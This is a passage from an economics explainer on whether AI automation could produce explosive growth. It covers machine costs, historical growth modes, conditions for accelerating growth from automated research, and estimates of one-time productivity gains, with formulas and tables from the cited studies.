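| 15,000 dollars | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 37,500 dollars | 16% | 32% | 38% |
| 115,000 dollars (with a robot) | 7% | 14% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 dollars | 1.6% | 3.2% | not possible |

If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, explosive growth would be impossible. Growth could still be several times the usual rate in rich countries, but depreciation would offset much of it because robots and chips wear out quickly. A good deal of work needs no robot, however, and robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them, though Erdil and Besiroglu concede that it is hard to predict by how much.

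The last row shows that automation can be profitable long before it makes growth fast. Trammell and Korinek derive the price below which firms would build a machine that fully replaces a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at 70 trillion dollars and the labour force at 165 million, or about 424,000 dollars per worker. With their weights of 0.7 and 0.3, firms would build such machines at any price below about 990,000 dollars. But an economy that paid this much for each machine would grow by less than 2 percent a year from accumulation, even if nothing wore out, so fast growth requires machines that are cheap as well as capable.

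The number of AI workers could grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers if their software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. If that continued, the number of AI workers would match the American labour force after another 40 months. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years in building things reduce growth only slightly.

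Erdil and Besiroglu take more seriously a doubt about what the extra output would be. When the number of people doubles, an economy can double its output by making more of the same things, but when the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much. They answer that even in rich countries most people live far below the standard of the wealthiest, so output could rise a great deal without any new products. That answer works for decades of fast growth but gets less convincing the longer the growth is supposed to last.

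Capital can grow fast even if machines can't do everything. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines without people, but consumer goods still require workers. Capital then grows at sA − δ. If consumer goods production is Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.35, consumption grows 6.3 percent a year when capital grows 18 percent. This result requires σ to be exactly 1 for consumer goods. If machines and workers were complements in making them, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back. Trammell and Korinek looked at the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence that such a process had begun.

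### Growth from ever cheaper computers

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from around 2001, reached an even higher growth rate by a different route. His model has three inputs: labour with a weight of 0.25, ordinary computers with 0.02, and all other capital with 0.50. The weights add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Growth comes from outside the model. Population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. Steady growth is then

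(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35)/(1 − 0.50 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

Once computers are cheap enough to replace workers, labour's weight moves to computers. Their weight rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and human population growth no longer matters:

(1 + 0.27 × 35)/(1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that human labour kept a weight of 0.05, growth would be about 31 percent and output would double every 27 months.

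The fast growth in this model lasts only as long as computers keep getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3 percent, the same as before automation. An economy in which output is proportional to capital doesn't need such progress to keep growing fast. Hanson's model is therefore better evidence that growth could be fast than that it would stay fast. He calls his figures conservative, and his assumption of diminishing returns is conservative. But he also assumes that capital never wears out and that people can build any amount of it instantly, which both favour fast growth.

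### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Raising growth from 2 to 18 percent would be a ninefold increase. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets history as a series of such jumps in the growth rate. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods of steady growth, which he calls modes.

| Mode | Became dominant | Output doubled every |
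|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern continued, a new mode could begin within a century, with world output doubling every week or two. In a later version of the paper, Hanson estimated that mode's doubling time in days.

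Two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third. The early figures are also weak, because they come from population estimates and the assumption that income per person hardly changed. Roodman fits much the same history with a single accelerating curve, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as mild fluctuations.

The date for industry is also odd. Hanson's preferred curve puts the midpoint of the transition in 2020, after two centuries of industrialisation, because the data show such a gradual change. This is the only transition with good records, and it doesn't look much like a sharp step. When Hanson tried a simpler curve with sharp transitions, he had to add a mode between farming and industry, which started around 1730 and doubled output every 58 years.

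Records for Britain are the most detailed. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight lines to the logarithm of output per person from 1270 to 1913, using figures for England alone before 1700. Their estimates of trend growth are:

| Period | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% a year |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% |
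| After 1822 | 1.03% |

The same record contains a clear level effect. The Black Death killed almost half the population in the mid-fourteenth century, and output per person was about 40 percent higher afterwards, but trend growth was 0.03 percent both before and after. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, growth nearly quadrupled and remained high. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, using earlier historical accounts, and checked nearby alternatives, so the exact years matter less than the change in the growth rate.

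Historians disagree about when this change began. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, argues that sustained growth started only around 1800. By his account, nearly all the growth in English income per person before 1750 came in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and the population fell in both periods. He calls such episodes efflorescences, bursts of prosperity that end once a cluster of innovations has spread. His clearest example is Holland, where output per person rose by 56 percent between the 1540s and the 1590s but by only another 4.4 percent over the next two centuries.

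Other historians see a gradual build-up in the same national accounts. Goldstone quotes De Pleijt and van Zanden, who call the Industrial Revolution "a continuation of trends going back to the late Middle Ages". Estimates of the early acceleration have also come down since the 1960s. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports estimates by Crafts in which the growth of British output per head rose only from 0.31 percent a year in 1700–1760 to 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. Steam engines and cotton mills were spreading by then, but they were still a small part of the economy.

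Economists also disagree about the nature of the change. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, each increase raised the growth rate, which then fell gradually until the next increase because the same yearly amount was a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

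*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity grew by 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. But much of the acceleration in output came from land becoming less important in production. As the economy came to depend less on an input that could not grow, it could grow faster with the same technical progress. Automation would similarly reduce the economy's dependence on labour.

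The Industrial Revolution therefore supports the claim that growth can rise to a new rate and stay there for generations. It gives much less support to the claim that such a rise can happen within a decade or two. The rise may also not be permanent, since by Jones's accounting most of the growth that followed in the United States came from sources that will run out.

### Land, energy and materials

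Land limited growth before the Industrial Revolution, and it or some other natural input could do so again once labour no longer does. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, which they call minerals or matter, and give it a weight of 0.10. Growth then ends even if machines do all the work. Each additional machine has less material to work with, so its return falls, and people stop adding to the capital stock when the return reaches 14 percent a year, just enough to cover depreciation and their impatience. Materials play the role that labour plays in the Solow model, so automation raises the level of output, possibly by a very large amount, but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

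As in the Solow model, technical progress can sustain growth. Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by the natural input's share of income, which they put at less than 5 percent today. With a share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital earns a third of income and the number of workers is constant. The same productivity growth would support output growth of 10 percent a year if the share were 10 percent, and 5 percent a year if it were 20 percent.

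The natural share could well rise. The calculation assumes a σ of 1 between natural inputs and everything else, which keeps the share constant however scarce land or energy becomes. If σ is lower, the share rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and growth depends on finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that σ for energy is well below 1 over short periods and higher over long ones. They infer that the share has stayed low because technological progress has kept raising the output from available resources. Today's low share is only partly reassuring, since an economy growing ten times as fast would need much faster improvements of this kind.

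In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek nevertheless conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if research were not automated. They call this result robust because it holds under almost any standard assumptions, and they consider a hard resource limit unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Their main condition is that saving is not negligible and machines do not reproduce too slowly. This condition is more demanding than it sounds, as the low growth rates in the tables above show, but the conclusion seems sound for machines that are capable and cheap.

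How long such growth could continue depends on the available energy, materials and land. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much energy to the Earth as people use, while Trammell and Korinek put the figure at more than 5,000. Rare-earth metals are less of a worry because they occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and people can extract them with enough energy. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

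If land and energy use rose in step with output, at 2 percent growth built-up areas would take more than two centuries to cover all habitable land, and energy use would take at least three and a half centuries to reach the supply of sunlight. At 18 percent growth, built-up areas would cover the land in 25 years, and energy use would reach the supply of sunlight in 42 to 52 years. Halving the land and energy needed for each unit of output would then delay these limits by only about four years.

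## When the growth rate itself keeps rising

In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth settles at 18 percent a year because machine productivity, A, stays at 0.5. The capital stock grows at sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the depreciation rate. If A instead rose by 1 percent a year and people kept investing 56 percent of output, the capital stock would be growing by 30 percent a year after 35 years and by 46 percent after 70. This is accelerating growth, unlike a step change, which takes an economy from one roughly constant growth rate to another.

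Productivity could rise much faster than 1 percent a year if machines also did research. In semi-endogenous models, progress continues only while the number of researchers grows, and that number cannot outgrow the population for long. Machine researchers would remove this limit, because economic output would fund more of them. Their discoveries would raise productivity and therefore output, and the extra output would fund still more machine researchers.

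### The condition for acceleration

Such a loop can speed up or run down, depending on how much each round adds. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it with one equation for output and one for the growth rate of productivity:

Y = A K^β

(dA/dt)/A = θ I^λ / A^φ

K now includes all the machines that do the work, I is the output spent on research, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes the returns to capital. It is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output, and lower if output also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as much research at the same time produces twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Jones measures with a different parameter that he also calls β.

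Suppose people permanently double their spending on research. This has a level effect, which eventually multiplies productivity by 2^(λ/φ). If people also double the capital stock, that multiplies output by 2^β. The two together multiply output by 2^(λ/φ + β). When the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, so each round pays for a larger one. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

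λ/φ + β > 1

For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from the study by Bloom and colleagues. Jones uses a similar value, one third. At 0.32, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, and growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

This condition leaves considerable room for inputs in fixed supply. Materials with a weight of 0.10 were enough to end growth in Korinek and Suh's model, which had no research. With automated research, the same materials lower β to 0.90, but the sum is still 1.22, so growth accelerates. If natural inputs and machines are complements, with a σ below 1, β falls as machines multiply, so the condition may hold for a while and then fail.

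The same sum helps explain why growth isn't accelerating now. While people do most of the work, capital has a weight of about 0.35, and adding 0.32 gives only 0.67. Automating research without automating production would leave capital's weight at 0.35, so λ/φ would have to be above 0.65, about twice the estimate, for growth to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not produce it on its own.

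### Infinite output at a finite date

When the condition holds, output eventually follows an equation of the form

dY/dt = k Y^c

with c greater than 1. Dividing by Y shows that the growth rate is kY^(c−1), so it rises as output rises. If growth starts at rate g, the solution is

Y(t) = Y(0) / [1 − (c − 1) g t]^(1/(c−1))

The bracket reaches zero after 1/((c − 1)g) years, when output becomes infinite. If β and λ are both 1 and λ/φ is 0.32, c is about 1.24. The table rounds this to 1.25 and uses an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, continuously compounded.

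| Years | Growth rate | Output | Output if growth stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a year | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 13% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 40% | 256 | 20 |
| 35 | 80% | 4,096 | 33 |
| 39 | 400% | 2.6 million | 49 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite | 55 |

The first doubling of output takes 6.4 years, the second 5.4 and the third 4.5. Each takes 16 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. How soon output diverges depends heavily on c. It would take 20 years if c were 1.5 and 200 years if c were 1.05.

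A growth rate can rise without limit while output stays finite on every date, as in the economy where machine productivity rises by a steady 1 percent a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this milder kind of acceleration is the more likely one. Ord writes about the capability of AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to output.

Ord's argument depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. In a toy model he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years. They also do the research, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. Speed becomes infinite only because the time per round shrinks towards zero. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, even a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any given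 date, and output stays finite however much each round adds. Chip factories and power stations take far longer than a week to build, so infinite output at a finite date, unlike the rising growth rate, is probably an artefact of equations in which every effect is immediate.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Growth in world output has accelerated before. Davidson points out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson's favoured explanation is the same loop with people in place of machines. When food was scarce, more output allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output.

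This loop broke around 1880, when people in developed countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

Another possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson found this less convincing than the demographic transition. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output, even with the diminishing returns to research that economists have observed. In the same models, the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find.

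The best evidence for the older loop comes from a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which Davidson cites. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as one would expect if more people meant more ideas. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120, but five regions is a small sample and ranking ancient technology involves some judgement.

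History seems to support the mechanism fairly well but offers hardly any support for the timing. Ancient output figures are too uncertain to show whether growth rose smoothly or in one slow step around the Industrial Revolution, and most research on very long-run growth favours a step. Roodman's single accelerating curve underpredicts how fast growth rose in that period. It also overpredicts growth since 1960, as it should if the loop had broken by then. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinite output by 2047, and the median date in Roodman's model for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson does not accept these dates as forecasts, because the model assumes that more output still leads to more people. But if machines could replace workers, an economy could again turn output into more labour, and the old dynamics could return.

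### Automating several kinds of research

Erdil and Besiroglu model research as a single activity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide it into sectors that improve one another, which they call an innovation network. Better chips can run more machine researchers, which can improve software, and better software gets more research out of the same chips. Besides this technological loop, their model has an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30 percent a year.

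In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, whether growth accelerates depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that machines perform in each. Their article about the results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for growth to accelerate, and that automating 8 percent doubles the long-run growth rate.

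A simplified calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. The number of machine workers depends on how much people spend on chips, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is, so research on chips and software multiplies the research workforce. Suppose capital has a weight of 0.35. Jones's estimates imply that doubling research eventually makes chips 2^5, or 32, times as good, and raises general productivity by a factor of 2^(1/3). For software, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so doubling research doubles efficiency. Growth then accelerates when

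production + 5 × chip research + software research + 0.5 × other research > 1

where each term stands for the share of that sector's tasks that machines perform. If the share is the same everywhere, the left side is 7.5 times that share, and the threshold is again about 13 percent. Compared with no automation, long-run growth is 1.4 times as fast at 4 percent automation, 2.3 times at 8 percent and almost 9 times at 12 percent. The effect is so uneven because each increase in automation also strengthens the effect of earlier ones.

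The coefficient on chip research is large because that research has historically produced large gains. The difference is even larger in the full model by Davidson and colleagues, where automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on acceleration as automating a task in final goods production. Fully automating software research puts the simplified sum exactly at the threshold, and also automating 5 percent of everything else raises it to about 1.3. In a similar case, their simulation reaches infinite output within six years, but close to the threshold this could take many decades.

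These results assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is exactly 1, so a task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it becomes. Income from machines that did 13 percent of the work would be about 8 percent of all income, even if there were a million times as many of them. Computers' share of income has been falling, which suggests that σ is not exactly 1.

If σ is below 1, additional machine work becomes less valuable as machines multiply, and the coefficients in the sum shrink. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening and credit it to Jones and Tonetti, whose simulations rely on it. A one-time automation of 13 percent of tasks would then produce a burst of growth that trails off. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still accelerate if machines take over further tasks quickly enough. The 13 percent is therefore best read as the threshold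 in a favourable case. With bottlenecks, the pace of automation matters at least as much as the share of tasks already automated.

### How strong the loop is now

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so researchers can estimate part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues follow it from more efficient software to more capable AI, then to more research, and back to more efficient software. At each step they ask by what percentage a 1 percent increase in one quantity raises the next. If the product of the three figures is above 1, progress in AI accelerates even without any growth in computing power or staff.

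Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Given their estimates for the other two steps, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold even though the engineers' figure is probably too high. But the gain per point has been increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

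This calculation leaves out the economic loops, which are slower but may be stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are a research group's judgements, supported only by qualitative arguments.

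Models of this kind also tend to treat researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. The objection seems right. More chips help only with tasks that AI can already do, so the loop could stall until AI can do the rest.

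Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of a system than others. For example, if training an AI system involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that process no longer needed any computing power. They also note that AI progress could accelerate without accelerating economic output if AI rapidly became better at improving software, where changes are easy to check, but not much better at other work.

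### The limits of acceleration

The obvious objection to all these models is that nothing physical can grow without limit, so a model that predicts infinite output must have left something out. Davidson accepts this but argues that every model applies only within some range, so the impossible endpoint doesn't show that the model is wrong about the years before it.

Growth could keep accelerating over a very wide range. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical limits would allow enough computation on Earth to run 10^17 machine workers, about ten million times the world's population. If each used as much energy as a person does today, sunlight would limit them to a much smaller number, though still far more than today's population. Acceleration could also end much earlier for less fundamental reasons. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits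 of computing, and the best possible neural network far short of what other designs could achieve.

Expanding into space would not remove the limit. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic, because the volume that explorers travelling at a constant speed could reach increases with the cube of time. After t years, that volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Output could grow faster than its physical inputs if people kept finding more valuable uses for them, but growth could keep accelerating only if the value obtained from each unit of energy rose at an accelerating rate.

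So acceleration must end, and over a long enough period it is a transition too. Ord describes how this might happen. As machines take over research, each round of the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth may continue at a constant, very high rate. Eventually improvements run out and output levels off. A single economy could show accelerating growth, then something that looks like a step change, and finally an enormous level effect.

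The height of the ceiling on output has little effect on when the economy reaches it. On the path in the table above, output is 1,000 times its starting level after 33 years and ten million times after 39. But growth is 56 percent a year at the lower level and more than 560 percent at the higher one, so the peak growth rate depends heavily on the ceiling and on how fast people and machines can build things.

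Before the ceiling limits growth, the models can help us judge whether growth is likely to speed up or fade, and which kinds of automation matter most. Ord adds that a curve that fits for only a few decades may still fit over a huge range of output, because so much of the increase happens in that time. The models are much less useful for predicting dates. Growth accelerates whether c is 1.05 or 1.25, but the divergence comes 160 years later at 1.05, and no existing measurement of the returns to research is precise enough to distinguish the two values.

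## How large and how fast a one-time gain could be

Automation can raise output greatly without causing a lasting acceleration in growth. If machines take over some tasks but people permanently keep the rest, output ends up higher by some factor and growth returns to its old rate. Published estimates of this factor range from less than 1.01 to 100. The range is wide because the factor depends on how many tasks machines take over, how cheaply they do them, how well more of one task makes up for less of another (σ), and what the displaced workers do next.

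### Ten-year estimates

Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its budget on translation, and machines make translation 40 percent cheaper. The company's costs fall by 2 percent, so it can produce about 2 percent more with the same money. Hulten's theorem (1978) extends this arithmetic to a whole economy. As long as the savings are small, the rise in productivity equals each task's share of spending times the saving on that task, added up across all tasks.

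Two well-known estimates of what AI will add over ten years use this method. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, the saving on labour costs, and labour's share of the costs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the formula from an early version of that paper with different numbers. The table follows the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

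| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The result differs by a factor of ten, although no input differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. The 60 percent comes from a study of the human abilities that jobs require, and Aghion and Bunel assume that it also holds as a share of GDP. Acemoglu takes the share of tasks where AI is profitable from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from using it in 23 percent of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping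 this figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the same study implies a share of about 50 percent after a decade.

The estimates of savings come from experiments with AI assistants. Acemoglu averages the results of two studies, one of analysts and one of customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a third, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was so narrow. Using the range of plausible values they found for all four inputs, Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

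Aghion and Bunel seem right about falling costs. The estimates of savings in both versions are harder to defend, because 2023 studies of tools that helped a person with a task are a poor guide to systems that do the whole task.

Both papers express a one-time gain as points of growth per year, so the annual figure depends on how long adoption takes. The 0.68 points are 6.8 percent divided by ten years. The same gain would add 1.4 points a year if firms adopted AI within five years, or 0.3 if they took twenty. Aghion and Bunel call the increase transitory, since the gains from adopting AI end once the whole economy has adopted it. The MIT Stone Center likewise notes that the annual rate in its calculator does not apply beyond the chosen period.

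Earlier waves of technology also raised productivity growth temporarily. In Europe, according to Aghion and Bunel, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1913, by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932 as electricity spread, and by 1.4 percent from 1933 to 1938. American productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent a year before 1996 to 2.2 percent during the computer and internet boom, then fell to 1.0 percent after 2007. In both cases growth was slower after the wave than before it, though the Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably contributed to that. While it lasted, a similar wave from AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity, or 0.8 points if it matched computers and the internet.

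Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, used the same method for the years up to 2030. They call their three cases scenarios rather than predictions and give no probabilities for them. In the middle one, AI could affect 30 percent of the tasks people do, and people actually use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks. Productivity rises by 57 percent wherever they use it, or by 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so total productivity rises by about

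0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or 3 percent.

| Scenario | Share of tasks AI performs in 2030 | Gain in productivity | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 13.4% | 32% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as productivity because automation also makes more investment in capital worthwhile, and most of the workers it displaces find other jobs. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent is also a productivity gain, so the GDP gain would probably be larger.

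Nearly all of the 32 percent gain in the extreme scenario comes after 2027, and by 2030 the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. Spread evenly over six years, the gain would add 4.7 points of growth a year. The scenarios end in 2030, mainly because they leave out robots.

Aghion and Bunel suggest that their estimate may be too low because AI can also help people find new ideas, which they expect to raise the growth rate permanently. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, additional research slowly raises the level of output but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. It would eventually be 10 percent larger if research stayed at its higher level after that. They treat this as a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

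### Unlimited software

Hulten's theorem weights each saving by the task's current share of spending, and that share changes as the task gets cheaper. The resulting error is small even in the extreme scenario, where the simple product is 14.4 percent and the full model gives 13.4 percent. But the theorem can't be used to predict what would happen if a task became almost free, which depends on σ.

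Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of a group of tasks that now make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that, with σ below 1, output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the earlier example of an economy that only puts up buildings, drawing plans was half of the economy. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives a factor of 2, which matches the table in that example.

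Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5 again, the factor is 1/0.98, so infinite software would make the country, in Jones's words, "just 2% richer". The gain is 0.9 percent at the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 6 percent at 0.75. People would soon have all the software they could use, but would still need food, housing and medical care.

The 2 percent share may be too low, because Jones and Tonetti support it with the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks or carmakers. Even if the true share were twice as high, the gain would only double, to about 4 percent at a σ of 0.5.

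Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume these tasks account for half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, doing all of them in unlimited quantities would raise GDP by about 19 percent.

This gain seems very small for a change that would put half the workforce out of a job. One reason is the assumption that nothing else changes, including the amount of physical work, so the accountants, programmers and managers whom the machines replace never work again. If they found other work, the gain would be larger.

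### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens when everyone does. They imagine a large number of equally important tasks on a line from 0 to 1, and a total input I, which one can think of as the number of workers. If I_i workers do task i, output is

Y = A [∫ I_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, equal to (σ−1)/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1.

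Before automation, the best arrangement is to spread the workers evenly, and output is then A × I. Machines now take over all but a fraction f of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. Since ρ is negative, an enormous I_i raised to the power ρ is practically zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the integral. If the workers on the remaining tasks carry on as before, and nobody joins them, output becomes

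Y = A × I × f^(1/ρ)

which is Jones and Tonetti's formula in different notation. With f at 0.1 and ρ at −1, output rises tenfold.

But 90 percent of the workers are now free. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of these has 1/f times as many workers as before, and output rises by that factor again:

Y = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With the same values, each remaining task has ten times as many workers, and the total gain is 100-fold. The two papers are compatible because Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from removing weak links, while Erdil and Besiroglu also count the gain from assigning more workers to the weak links that remain.

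The table shows both gains for a range of cases, starting with software and cognitive work.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3, freed workers idle | σ = 0.3, freed workers move | σ = 0.5, freed workers idle | σ = 0.5, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
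| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

For cognitive work, the gain at a σ of 0.3 is 78 percent if all the freed workers move to other jobs, compared with 19 percent if they stay idle. The true figure would lie between the two, because a lawyer who retrains as an electrician is unlikely to be as good as one with twenty years' experience.

If freed workers move to the remaining tasks and σ is 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves, whether from 100 to 50 percent or from 10 to 5. Most of the eventual gain therefore comes near the end. Jones concludes that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Their timing depends on how quickly people automate the last tasks.

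The evidence on σ is consistent with very different results. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey of studies that found values between 0.45 and 0.87 (a ρ between −1.2 and about −0.15). If, as Jones and Tonetti argue, such figures are upper bounds for σ between tasks, the columns for 0.3 deserve at least as much weight as those for 0.5.

If σ is 0.3, which means a ρ of −2.3, output still rises 27-fold when only a tenth of the tasks remain. It would rise at least tenfold however low σ was, because every remaining task would have ten times as many people working on it. In this case, Erdil and Besiroglu concede more than they need to when they say that a ρ below −2 would prevent a massive increase in output. But these gains depend on the freed workers being able to do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include running a kindergarten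 class and rewiring a renovated building. Many people could learn either job, but not quickly.

### A limited supply of machine workers

The calculation also assumes that machines do unlimited amounts of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu list this first among the weaknesses of their argument. They point out that if machines never supplied more than nine times as much work on any task as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even if machines could do every task.

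Their formula can be adapted to a limited supply of machines. A machine worker is a machine that does as much work as one person. In this example, machines can do 90 percent of tasks, σ is 0.5, and people work wherever they are most useful.

| Machine workers per person | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 9 | 10 times |
| 90 | 53 times |
| 900 | 92 times |
| No limit | 100 times |

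With up to nine machine workers per person, there are enough people to do the tasks that machines can't do, so nine machines and one person produce as much as ten people. Beyond that, people are fully occupied with those tasks, and each further machine adds less.

Output cannot grow by a larger factor than the total workforce, human and machine, which rules out the formula's most extreme results. With a σ of 0.87, the top of the survey's range, the formula gives a 49-million-fold rise in output from automating 90 percent of tasks. That would require at least 49 million machine workers for every person.

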